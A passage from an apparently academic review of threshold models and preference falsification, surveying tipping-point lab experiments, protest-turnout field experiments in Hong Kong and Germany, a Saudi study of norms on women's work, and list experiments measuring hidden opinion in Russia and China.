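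The tipping point in this example is about 24%. It falls to between 16% and 17% if people remember only their last five partners, and approaches 50% as memory lengthens. Ordinary members follow the same rule in every case, but the tipping point depends on how much what they see varies by chance. This is close to Macy and Evtushenko's finding that a little randomness can carry a cascade past a gap. Centola's co-author Andrea Baronchelli notes in *Tipping points in social convention* that the critical share should vary with identifiable features of the setting. So 25% is a result for these groups playing this game, and there is no reason to expect it in a legislature or a profession.

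### Groups that get stuck

Centola's confederates were told never to give in, and the new name was no better than the old one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied whether a group will abandon a harmful norm without anyone planted in it. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, students were paired at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over time, a growing number earned more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had changed.

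Two students who chose different colours both paid a penalty, and a student's penalty was larger when more of the group was choosing the other colour. The first people to choose green therefore paid the most. From the payoffs, the researchers derived each person's threshold:

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p.

Here b is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers, p is the maximum penalty, and γ, which means something different in Tanase's formula, is the number of rounds by which a person believes her own switch will speed up the change. Someone who believes she makes no difference has γ = 0 and joins when the share choosing green reaches 0.5 − 0.5b/p. The researchers take that level as the group's tipping point, because beyond it even people who expect to influence no one do better by switching.

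The researchers set the tipping point at 43%, 30% or 23% by changing b and p. The model predicted that groups would switch from blue to green only if the tipping point was below about 35%. Using the researchers' estimates of γ, which average 1.73 with a standard deviation of 1.91, about 1% of people have a threshold of zero or less, and so would go first, when the tipping point is 43%. When it is 30%, about 55% do. Although the payoffs differed only moderately between these two cases, most groups of 20 would have had no instigator at 43%, even once everyone preferred green.

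In a fourth condition, the students chose the size of the penalty themselves. Five more conditions kept the tipping point at 43% and changed something else.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher gain from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
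| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the longest-standing supporters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of the group's preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions, or 96%. The 2021 journal version, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, reports the same figure. The one error was a group with a tipping point of 23% that the model predicted would change but did not. Half of the 24 groups changed, so guessing the same outcome every time would have been right half the time. The researchers had estimated the spread of γ from their own data, which could have inflated the model's accuracy. But the model still did well when they estimated the spread from half of the conditions and predicted the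 rest. They also report that it gives the correct outcome for all of Centola's groups.

The other five conditions give much less support to the idea that payoffs alone determine the outcome. With the same tipping point of 43%, none of the baseline groups changed, but 16 of the 30 groups in these conditions did. A forecaster who applied the 35% rule to all 54 groups would have been right about 37 of them, or 69%. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to an increase in γ, which they estimate at 345% for a poll and 258% for public information. They had anticipated that such interventions would work by changing expectations, but they calculated the size of the increase from the outcomes, so the model explained these results without predicting them.

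These conditions also suggest that thresholds can change. Since γ is part of each person's threshold, a poll lowers thresholds without changing what anyone wants or is paid. The researchers had told everyone from the start how quickly preferences would shift, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the baseline groups got stuck. The students knew that most of them would be better off with green, but they still waited for one another. The most natural explanation is that the poll gave them a shared moment at which to expect others to move. That fits Chwe's emphasis on common knowledge better than Granovetter's picture of people counting those who have already acted.

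Faster information did not have this effect. When students could see one another's choices immediately, they tried to start a change less often than in the baseline, apparently because would-be instigators learned sooner that most people were still choosing blue.

When the students set the penalty themselves, they chose one that put the tipping point at 40% on average, and they raised it over time. The researchers think the students wanted to avoid the losses of a transition. Students were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot of money by not matching their partner's choice. Members of a group can therefore help enforce a norm that costs all of them money, without a government compelling them.

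People who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform in separate tests, which is further evidence of stable differences between people. Most of them lost money by going first, even in groups that changed. Rewarding the longest-standing supporters of the winning colour produced instigators in all six groups, but only three groups tipped. The researchers point out that this reward does not encourage people who are slightly less willing than the instigators, and a cascade needs them too. In Granovetter's model, a cascade likewise stops if someone has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1.

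### Why there is no single critical share

The 25% and 35% figures from the two sets of group experiments measure different things. Centola's 25% is the share of committed people that experimenters had to add to a group to overturn its convention. Andreoni's 35% is the highest tipping point that groups tended to reach on their own, and it would range from 30% to 40% depending on how much people's beliefs about their own influence varied. Neither is an estimate of how many dissidents a country needs, so they don't support a rule that a minority of 25% to 35% can change a society.

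The number depends on the assumptions. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's calculation, where thresholds centre on 50%, a committed bloc of one-ninth was enough. There may also be no tipping point. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* compares Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under an increasing load, each of which snaps at its own threshold and passes its share of the load to the others. A bundle of similar fibres gives way at once, but if the thresholds are widely spread, the damage can build up gradually with no single breaking point. The thresholds Lazzaro's team measured were widely spread for all seven products.

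Because the results vary, a forecaster needs to know the payoffs, memories and expectations of the particular group. An adviser who tells a campaign that it needs a quarter of the population has no good evidence for that number outside the naming game.

### Running the same history several times

Granovetter argued that identical populations could have very different histories, but a riot can't be rerun to test this. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, instead ran several copies of an online music market. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

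All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar visitors, so any differences between them must have come from chance and from how visitors responded to one another. The researchers measured a song's unpredictability by the average difference in its share of downloads between worlds. A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another contributes a difference of 8 percentage points. The choices of visitors who saw no download counts showed how popular each song would have been without social influence.

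Social influence made success both more unequal and less predictable. Both effects grew when the site strengthened that influence by listing the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but, in the researchers' words, "any other result was possible". A forecaster who knew how much people liked each song could have ruled out some outcomes, but could not have picked the winner with any confidence. Later experiments of the same kind, with participants who differed considerably in age, background and taste, gave similar results.

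The music-download experiment measures unpredictability more directly than any other experiment on social influence. Its results support Granovetter's general point but don't show that his mechanism was responsible. The researchers did not measure anyone's threshold, and the same pattern would arise if each download simply made the next one a little more likely. Visitors to a music site can also download several songs, which compete for attention, whereas each person in Granovetter's riot example decides only whether to join.

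The music experiment is consistent with Macy and Evtushenko's finding that individual errors can make groups more predictable, because the visitors had no single outcome to converge on. When dozens of songs are about equally good, early chance events can determine which one takes the lead.

In their next experiment, the researchers inverted the counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that most songs' false popularity became real over time among the 12,207 participants. The very best songs recovered in the long run, however, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. A false impression of what others think can therefore sustain itself for a long time, though people's own preferences still limit its effect.

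### What the laboratory leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the payoffs. Andreoni's groups changed reliably at a tipping point of 30% because the gain from change was 40% of the maximum penalty, and they never changed in the baseline because it was only 14%. Nobody can measure the corresponding ratio in a real society, where the gain might be a freer press and the penalty the loss of a job. The 96% accuracy shows that a threshold model works when its inputs are known, but Kuran argued that nobody knows them for real societies.

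The researchers also chose the group size. Andreoni's simulations suggest that size matters little beyond ten people, yet under the same payoffs three of the six smaller groups changed and none of the larger ones did. Whether the results extend to millions of people, who see only a few of the others and don't all start at the same time, depends on network effects, which these experiments removed by letting everyone meet everyone.

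The most important thing these experiments lack for studying preference falsification is fear. People choosing a gamble in private risk only a few points, and Lazzaro's team warns that its results may not apply to behaviour that is public, morally charged or tied to identity. Andreoni's students did face a penalty for being different, but they earned about $36 on average for a session of under 75 minutes, and nobody could dismiss or arrest them afterwards. They also knew how the preferences of the people around them were changing, which people who falsify their preferences hide from one another. To study people with something to lose, researchers have had to run experiments on real protests.

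## Field experiments that tell people what others think or will do

Field experiments change how many people participants expect to turn up to a real protest, because researchers cannot control how many actually do. Researchers ask people to guess what others think or plan to do, tell a random selection of them the true figure, and then record what everyone does. Because the selection is random, neither homophily nor a common shock can explain a difference between those who received the figure and those who did not.

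Experimenters need participants' prior guesses because the same figure raises some people's estimates and lowers others'. A student told that 17% of students plan to march raises her estimate if she had guessed 5% and lowers it if she had guessed 40%. If expectations affect behaviour, people who guessed too low and people who guessed too high may respond in opposite ways, and an average over both groups could show no effect.

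The experiments test Granovetter and Kuran's shared assumption that expecting more participants makes a person more likely to join, or at least no less likely. Economists call this strategic complementarity. The opposite, strategic substitutability, is when people become less likely to act as they expect others to do more. If expecting a larger crowd keeps people at home, no choice of threshold distribution can make the basic model fit, because F, the share of people whose thresholds are met, never falls as expected participation rises.

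### A march in Hong Kong

For years, Hong Kong's democracy movement marched on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to China in 1997. An estimated half a million people joined in 2003, and the government withdrew the security bill they opposed. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied the 2016 march through three online surveys of students at one of the city's universities. All 1,234 students in the final sample were born in Hong Kong or had moved there before high school.

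A week before the march, students said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the others did, with a bonus for accurate guesses. The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two-thirds of the students of their guesses and told them the true share, 17%. Everyone then guessed how many would actually march. Two weeks afterwards, the researchers asked who had gone.

Among students who had guessed too low, the message raised expected turnout from about 8% to 13%. Among those who had guessed too high, it lowered expected turnout from about 28% to 19%. Attendance moved the other way in both groups. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

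| Earlier guess | Received the true figure | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Raising students' expectations cut attendance by 2.1 percentage points, and lowering them increased it by 6.4 points. Because the same message had opposite effects on the two groups, the result is hard to attribute to the reminder itself. If students had been trying to please the researchers, they would more likely have reported marching after learning that it was popular.

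The weakness is that only 37 participants marched. The fall of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the rise of 6.4 points depends on a comparison group in which one of 113 people marched. If three had marched, the rise would have been 4.6 points. Cantoni and colleagues simulated 10,000 random reassignments of the message, and the results confirmed their original significance tests. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the sizes of the effects are very uncertain.

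Attendance was also self-reported. A list experiment suggested that these students answered honestly about most sensitive political views, though not about their support for violence. No arrests had followed the march, so students had little reason to hide that they had gone.

The students were not randomly assigned to guess high or low, so the two groups also differed in other ways. Cantoni's team used 47 student characteristics to predict each guess. The part of the guess that these characteristics did not explain still predicted how students responded to the message. This makes it less likely that politics or background explains the groups' different responses, but unmeasured differences could still matter.

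Combining both groups, the researchers estimate that each additional percentage point of expected turnout reduces a student's chance of marching by about 0.55 points. If organisers recruited an extra 2% of students and everyone heard about it, this estimate would imply that some others stay away and turnout rises by only about 1.3 points, whereas in a cascade the newcomers would draw others in. The researchers warn against taking the 0.55 too literally, because the message also changed expectations about turnout across the city.

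### Free riding against safety in numbers

Free riding is the classic explanation for such a result. A successful protest benefits everyone who shares its aims, including those who stayed at home, but only the marchers bear the heat and the risk of arrest. Suppose a student thinks it would take 50,000 people to worry the government. If she expects 80,000, she can stay at home and still get what she wants, but if she expects 45,000, she may feel needed.

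Threshold models rely on the opposite force, safety in numbers. Some theorists add that people enjoy being part of a success, which a larger crowd makes more likely. Both forces can act on the same person. She might stay at home if she expects 1,000 marchers because marching seems dangerous and futile, march if she expects 45,000, and stay at home again if she expects 80,000. Granovetter's cautious rioter similarly leaves when the riot gets too large.

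Free riding can explain the Hong Kong result only if students overestimate their own importance or feel a duty that weakens when others seem to be doing enough. As in Kuran's model, one student among the 26,000 people who marched makes almost no difference to the outcome, so a purely selfish student should stay at home whether she expects 8% or 13% of her fellow students to go.

The evidence that students saw marching as a contribution to a common good is indirect. More altruistic students were more likely to march than less altruistic students with similar politics and expectations. But altruistic people may march for many reasons, and this correlation doesn't show that they respond to how many others march.

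Cantoni and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, and the risk of a crackdown may have mattered more to them. Or some students may have marched to show friends how committed they were, which is easier to do in a small march. Those who marched after lowering their estimates had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than marchers who had received no information, but only 11 marchers had received no information. In a survey of 59 participants in the 2017 march, 27 said being politically active was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they had expected the march to bring political change.

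The researchers expect substitution mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests. They argue that where all protest is illegal, a crackdown is almost certain whatever the size of the crowd, so a larger crowd lowers the risk to each protester. People also have less reason to leave the work to others in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. The argument is sensible, but data from one march cannot test it.

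### Rival demonstrations in Germany

Hager, Hensel and colleagues, in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, compared supporters and opponents of demonstrations held by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in Berlin in May 2018 and in Erfurt in May 2019. Left-leaning groups organised counter-demonstrations. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 people who sympathised with one side or the other.

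The researchers collected turnout forecasts from people familiar with the organisers, such as police and journalists. Each respondent saw a randomly chosen forecast, low or high, for their own side and another for the opposing side. In Berlin the forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000, and in Erfurt 1,000 and 3,000. Respondents then said how likely they were to attend.

AfD supporters who saw the high forecast for their own demonstration were 6.1 percentage points (15%) less likely to say they would attend than those who saw the low one. Left-leaning respondents who saw the high forecast for theirs were 5.8 points (23%) more likely to say they would attend. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group.

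Most of this evidence concerns intentions, which predict attendance poorly. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march but only 3% did. The German researchers therefore asked participants to send photographs of themselves at the demonstration. Nobody did in Erfurt and few did in Berlin, but left-leaning respondents who had seen the high forecast for their own side were significantly more likely to send one. Among AfD supporters, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

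The respondents were also unusually active. They had attended five protests on average, and 34% said they were certain to attend this one. The results come from people already close to a movement and provide little evidence about the silent majority whose first public act would matter most in a preference cascade.

Hager and colleagues suggest that social rewards explain the difference between the sides. Left-leaning respondents knew more protesters and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs had joined the counter-demonstration with electronic music, while the AfD offered speeches. In a separate survey of the general population, 54% said they would scorn the AfD's Berlin demonstrators and 20% said they would praise them, compared with 24% and 43% for the counter-demonstrators. A larger crowd brings more attention, which people welcome if they expect praise but not if they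 expect scorn.

The researchers had not registered these explanations in advance, and the two sides differed in many other ways. One result does fit the social account, which predicts that people attached to a movement are less tempted to leave the work to others. The high forecast reduced the intention to attend by 0.08 standard deviations among AfD supporters who had protested before, and by 0.4 among those who had not. A movement that predicts a large crowd might therefore keep its regulars but discourage newcomers, though the researchers did not assign protest experience at random.

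### Why older surveys disagree

Earlier research had found that people who said they expected larger protests were more likely to protest themselves. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, describes this pattern in three sets of surveys: Bert Klandermans's study of a Dutch union movement in the 1970s, Karl-Dieter Opp's study of West German opponents of nuclear power in the 1980s, and work by Opp and two colleagues on the East German revolution of 1989.

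The students in Hong Kong showed a similar pattern before they received any information. Of those who overestimated how many others planned to march, 26% planned to go themselves, compared with 14% of those who underestimated it. But the experiment found that raising expectations reduced attendance, so it would have been wrong to conclude from this pattern that expecting a crowd attracts people.

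A correlation between expecting large crowds and marching can appear in surveys even if expectations influence no one. People who have decided to march may expect large crowds because they assume that others feel as they do, or because they judge the whole city by their many activist friends. When researchers ask about a movement after it has succeeded, people's recollections of what they expected are probably also influenced by what happened, as Cantoni's team points out.

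Results can also differ depending on whether a study measures plans or actions. Among the Hong Kong students who received no information, the high guessers were more likely to plan to march but less likely to have marched. One of the 113 high guessers marched, compared with 10 of the 288 low guessers. These counts are very small. The low guessers were also closer to the true turnout of 3%, so they may have been better informed about the march.

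The surveys and the experiment may also both be right about different situations. Kurzman finds little sign that people in routine politics, such as elections, join the side they expect to win, but consistent evidence that they do so when normal life has broken down. An annual march is closer to routine politics than East Germany in 1989 was. He also notes that researchers generally infer free riding because people do not admit to it, so surveys that ask about motives will tend to miss it.

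Some studies come closer to showing cause and effect. Cantoni and colleagues cite research that found more protest where an online social network spread in Russia and where mobile phones spread in Africa, and greater participation among Chilean students whose peers took part. But people also learn through phones and friends where to meet and whether the cause is worth supporting. These findings therefore show that social contact can increase protest, but they don't isolate the effect of expected turnout.

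### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

The strongest evidence that correcting a misperception changes behaviour comes from *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020). In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work, and few married women worked outside the home at the time. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29.

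In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many of their neighbours in the room agreed, an example of pluralistic ignorance. A national online survey of about 1,500 men found 82% support, and 92% of respondents underestimated it. When a list experiment let men answer without revealing their views, support was almost the same, at 80%.

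Half of the men in Riyadh, chosen at random, then saw on their phones how their group had answered. Every man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. The information raised sign-ups from 23% to 32%. Among men who had underestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33%, close to the 31% among the other men, whose sign-up rate did not change.

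The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day interviewing job, either by telephone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It first told some of the women, chosen at random, about the 82% support in the national survey.

| Outcome | Without the information | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
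| Husband signs wife up for job service, same day | 23% | +9 points |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home, 3–5 months later | 6% | +10 points |
| Wife has had an interview for such a job, 3–5 months later | 1% | +5 points |
| Woman chooses the interviewing job in malls | 18% | +15 points |
| Woman turns up for that job | 15% | +11 points |

The results from months later rely on husbands' reports, and the researchers lost 24% of the original sample, though they found no sign that the losses differed between the groups. Employment outside the home rose slightly but not significantly, and the sample was too small to detect a modest change. The company's attendance records are better evidence of behaviour, but they cover only one day's work.

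Even after the correction, about two-thirds of the men chose the gift card, so mistaken beliefs about the neighbours were not the only obstacle. The statement they had agreed with was also mild. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a study of male and female students at King Saud University, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. A man can learn that his neighbours would allow his wife to work and still expect them to think it harms her children.

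The effect was as large among men who already approved of women working as in the full sample. These men did not need persuading, which suggests that the information reassured them instead. Among the 65 men who disapproved, the estimated effect was also positive but too uncertain to interpret.

Men in Riyadh learned how many others approved of women working outside the home, whereas students in Hong Kong learned how many others planned to protest. In Kuran's terms, the men corrected their beliefs about private preferences but may not have changed their estimate of how many wives would go out to work. They could act on the correction alone because a woman can take a job without waiting for other women to do so. The main deterrent was the disapproval the men expected from neighbours, and the information reduced that expectation.

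The effect also appeared without common knowledge. In their model of social stigma, Bursztyn and colleagues assume for simplicity that the perceived level of support is common knowledge, but in the experiment each man read the result on his own phone without knowing who else had seen it. Chwe's protesters, by contrast, need to know that others know, because they are in danger if they act alone.

### When numbers attract people

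These experiments suggest that learning that many others approve of an act or will take part encourages people when high numbers make the act less shameful or dangerous and nobody else can do it for them. For example, a Saudi family earns the wages from a wife's job outside the home only if she takes the job, so her husband gains nothing if only his neighbours' wives work. High numbers can also attract people to a protest that they enjoy and that the public approves of. They are more likely to deter people when a protest serves a common aim that others seem able to achieve, when a larger crowd carries more risk, or when people are drawn partly by belonging to a committed few.

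Researchers assembled most of this account after seeing the results. A theorist can explain an increase in turnout by safety in numbers and a decrease by free riding, just as hidden preferences can explain an uprising or its absence. A better test would measure how risky, enjoyable and publicly approved a protest is, predict the direction of the effect, and only then inform people about turnout. Until someone does this successfully, a forecaster who learns that more people are joining a movement can't be sure that the news will bring in others.

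None of the experiments observed a full cascade. Each gave information to individuals and measured their response, which is only the first step. The German result for the left shows how far that step can fall short of a cascade. For the higher forecast to come true, raising the Berlin forecast from 5,000 to 10,000 would have to attract another 5,000 people. At 5.8 points, that requires about 86,000 people as responsive as the respondents, even if everyone who intends to go does so. If intentions turned into attendance at the Hong Kong rate, it would require roughly half a million.

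The Saudi follow-up offered the best chance of seeing influence spread, because the men who received the information lived among men who did not. Months later, the informed men still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support than the other men did, so the correction had lasted but had not spread enough to close the gap. A lack of discussion may explain this. In another survey by the researchers, most men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged support the most.

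Any spread would have made the measured effects look smaller, because it would have changed the behaviour of the men in the comparison group. To detect a cascade, researchers would have to inform some people in certain neighbourhoods and nobody in others, then track whether uninformed people in the first group of neighbourhoods also changed, and whether the change kept growing after the information stopped.

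## Surveys designed to detect hidden opinions

In a preference cascade, people reveal opinions they had hidden until it became safe to speak. Anyone who predicts one is therefore claiming that people are hiding opinions now, and researchers can try to check that claim before any upheaval.

People who mislead their neighbours about their opinions will probably mislead an interviewer too. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that must all hold before a respondent gives a false answer because a question is sensitive. She must have some person or organisation in mind, believe that they could find out her answer, believe that they prefer a particular answer, and expect a consequence such as embarrassment, a fine or prison if she gives a different one. If researchers can remove any one of these conditions, she no longer has this reason to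 lie.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment is meant to remove the second condition by making it impossible to work out what any one person said. In an invented example, researchers randomly divide 1,600 people into two groups of 800. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says how many are true of them, but not which. The other group reads the same four statements plus "I support the government", and each person again gives only a number.

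Suppose the averages are 2.1 and 2.9. The researchers formed the groups at random, so the harmless statements should add about 2.1 to both averages. The extra 0.8 comes from the sensitive statement, so an estimated 80% of people support the government. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who answered "three" is one of them.

This secrecy costs a great deal of precision. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

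√(1/800 + 1/800) = 0.05,

and the 95% interval is about 10 percentage points either way. True support could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. If 86% of people said they supported the government when asked directly, the apparent gap of 6 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group.

List experiments are imprecise because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the harmless ones add noise to the answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take 28,000 people. With a sample of 1,000, researchers have a good chance of detecting dishonesty only if it shifts the direct answers by more than 16 points. Even with 2,000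 people, they can reliably detect differences between subgroups only if those differences exceed 20 points. Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that adding a fifth statement does not change how they count the other four. An answer of zero or five does not keep a person's opinion secret. A government opponent who owns no bicycle and agrees with none of the other harmless statements would have to answer "zero", which reveals her opposition as clearly as a direct reply.

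### What decades of list experiments found

Blair and colleagues collected published and unpublished list experiments from 1984 to the end of 2017 and compared their estimates with answers to direct questions on the same topics. The gaps between the two were typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and in some fields they were close to zero. The table uses figures from *Errata*, a later note that corrects several numbers in the article's text. A positive gap means that the share of people reporting the view or behaviour was higher under direct questioning than in the list estimate.

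| Subject | Average gap, in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | +14.2 | Half of comparable studies should fall between +4.5 and +23.9 |
| Selling one's vote | −8.4 | 95% interval from −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Racial prejudice | About +4 | 95% interval from −2.4 to +9.5 |
| Attitudes to gay men and lesbians | −1.8 where researchers expected overstatement, −1.0 where they expected understatement | Both intervals include zero |

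The first row, from 21 studies, is the best general evidence for Kuran's claim that people living under dictatorships exaggerate their support. But the range is wide, so the average is a poor guide to any one country. The third row is surprising because the gap would be negative if people were hiding racial prejudice. Researchers presumably run list experiments on subjects they expect people to lie about, so small gaps even there are a reason not to assume that people's private opinions differ greatly from their public ones.

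People can also be selective about what they hide. After Kenya's 2007 election, list experiments and direct questions gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money was clearly higher than the direct one.

### Putin's popularity

Researchers have tested these methods mainly in Russia. For *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran list experiments in early 2015, when Vladimir Putin's approval ratings were very high. They asked people how many politicians on a list they supported, and added Putin's name to the list for half the sample. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, an earlier memo on the project, reports that the same surveys included the usual question about whether people supported his activities.

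In January 2015, survey respondents who were shown a list of three party leaders and asked how many they supported gave an average of 1.11. Those whose list also included Putin averaged 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did. Frye's team concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 and found a much larger gap (*Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, 2023). That alone would suggest that many Russians had begun to lie to pollsters, which is plausible because the state had become more repressive. But the researchers also ran placebo tests with names that people had little reason to lie about, including Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. If people answered honestly, these tests should show no gap.

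| Politician and date | Support when asked directly | Support from a list experiment | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% on two lists | 23 and 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
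| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Russians are probably not afraid to admit that they dislike Castro. The researchers attribute most of the gap between direct questions and list estimates to artificial deflation, the tendency to undercount items on longer lists. If one person in five skipped an item because of the extra name, the estimate would fall by 20 points even if nobody was hiding their opinion. When the researchers used lists of statements instead of politicians, the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

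The Putin gap is hard to explain by fear, because Russians would also have to be falsifying their views of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin, yet answering honestly about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just jailed. The list and direct estimates of Navalny's support almost matched in March 2021, at 23% and 22%. If deflation also lowered his list estimate, his real support was higher than either figure.

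Frye's team considers it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated, but cannot rule out some falsification. The researchers cannot simply subtract the placebo gaps from Putin's, because the placebo gaps differ between politicians. Subtracting them from his June 2021 gap leaves anything from about −1 to 11 points of hidden opposition, before allowing for sampling error. The researchers don't know why deflation was so much worse than in 2015. Interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, and the polling company had taken over the random assignment, but neither change obviously explains it. Other researchers ran a similar experiment with online samples and got list estimates that were too high.

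List experiments may still be useful for tracking change. Between June 2021 and June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points in direct questions and by a similar amount in list experiments. If deflation stayed constant, much of that increase was probably sincere. But the share of people who agreed to be interviewed fell from 54% to 43% over the same period, and if Putin's opponents were more likely to refuse, both methods would have overstated the rise. The argument over the polls has continued, and an opinion piece in the Russian investigative outlet IStories (2024) described it alongside monthly Levada Center surveys that put approval at 85–87%.

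### A purge in the middle of a survey

Chinese authorities restrict what researchers may ask, so Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, used an existing national survey. In September 2006 the Communist Party abruptly dismissed Chen Liangyu, its popular leader in Shanghai, and accused him of corruption. Foreign media mostly described the case as a power struggle. The survey's interviewers happened to be working in Shanghai at the time, and spoke to 119 people there before the news and 281 afterwards.

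Jiang and Yang chose three questions with a politically safe answer, such as whether people agreed that "Following the government can never be wrong". They compared these with three less sensitive questions, on how happy people were, whether courts always agree with the government, and who had benefited most in the previous ten years. Supporters of the purge should have become happier and thought better of the courts. People who privately resented it should have moved the other way, without feeling much need to disguise their answers. In a separate online test with 311 people, the safe-answer questions proved more sensitive than the others.

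They then compared the change in answers in Shanghai with the change elsewhere over the same weeks, to remove any nationwide trend. Expressed support in Shanghai rose by up to 35% of a standard deviation. Happiness fell by 51%, belief in the courts' independence fell by 42%, and the share who named officials as the main beneficiaries did not change significantly. Anyone reading only the answers to the political questions would have concluded that the purge had made the government more popular.

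The weak point is inferring hidden opposition from unhappiness. A Shanghai resident might sincerely believe that people should follow the government and still be sad to lose a competent local leader, or worried about what Beijing would do to the city. Jiang and Yang have two replies. After the purge, people whose expressed support was unexpectedly high tended to have unexpectedly low scores on the less sensitive questions, so the divergence appeared within individuals. People also expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they might have mistaken for officials. Neither pattern was significant before the purge, but there were so few early interviews that the researchers could easily have missed one. The second reply is more convincing, because an interviewer's age is unlikely to change what someone privately thinks.

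The method measures changes in standard deviations, so it cannot estimate what share of people were lying. But it shows that falsification can change within weeks. In Kuran's model, a purge that makes dissent more dangerous raises everybody's threshold, so an estimate of hidden opposition from August 2006 would have been out of date by October.

Falsification was greatest among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users, public employees and people who grew up during the Cultural Revolution. Jiang and Yang think these groups had other sources of information and more to lose. Later online list experiments in China instead suggested that opposition to the Communist Party was widespread and not concentrated among the wealthy, educated and urban. Both findings can be true, since the people who exaggerate their support most after a purge need not be the party's main opponents. Earlier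 list experiments in the World Values Survey found no falsification in China.

### Was the surge after Crimea a cascade?

These studies look for a gap between private and public opinion, but not for a chain of people influencing one another. *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?* (Hale, 2021) looks for both, and is one of the few direct tests of a cascade using opinion data. Putin's ratings soared after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Hale proposes that much of this surge was a cascade of reputation-seeking, in which people professed support because they saw it becoming the respectable position. Political scientists usually treat such surges as sincere patriotism.

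Hale used a survey of the same Russians, conducted in 2012 and again in 2015. His supplementary materials (2021) define a "rallier" as someone who did not claim in 2012 to have voted for Putin that year, but said in 2015 that they would vote for him now. For example, someone who said in 2012 that she had voted for the Communist candidate, and in 2015 that she would now choose Putin, is a rallier. If she also said in 2015 that she had voted for Putin in 2012, she contradicted herself, and Hale classes her as a "dissembling rallier". Using a list experiment as well, he estimates that three-quarters of ralliers were dissembling in at least some way.

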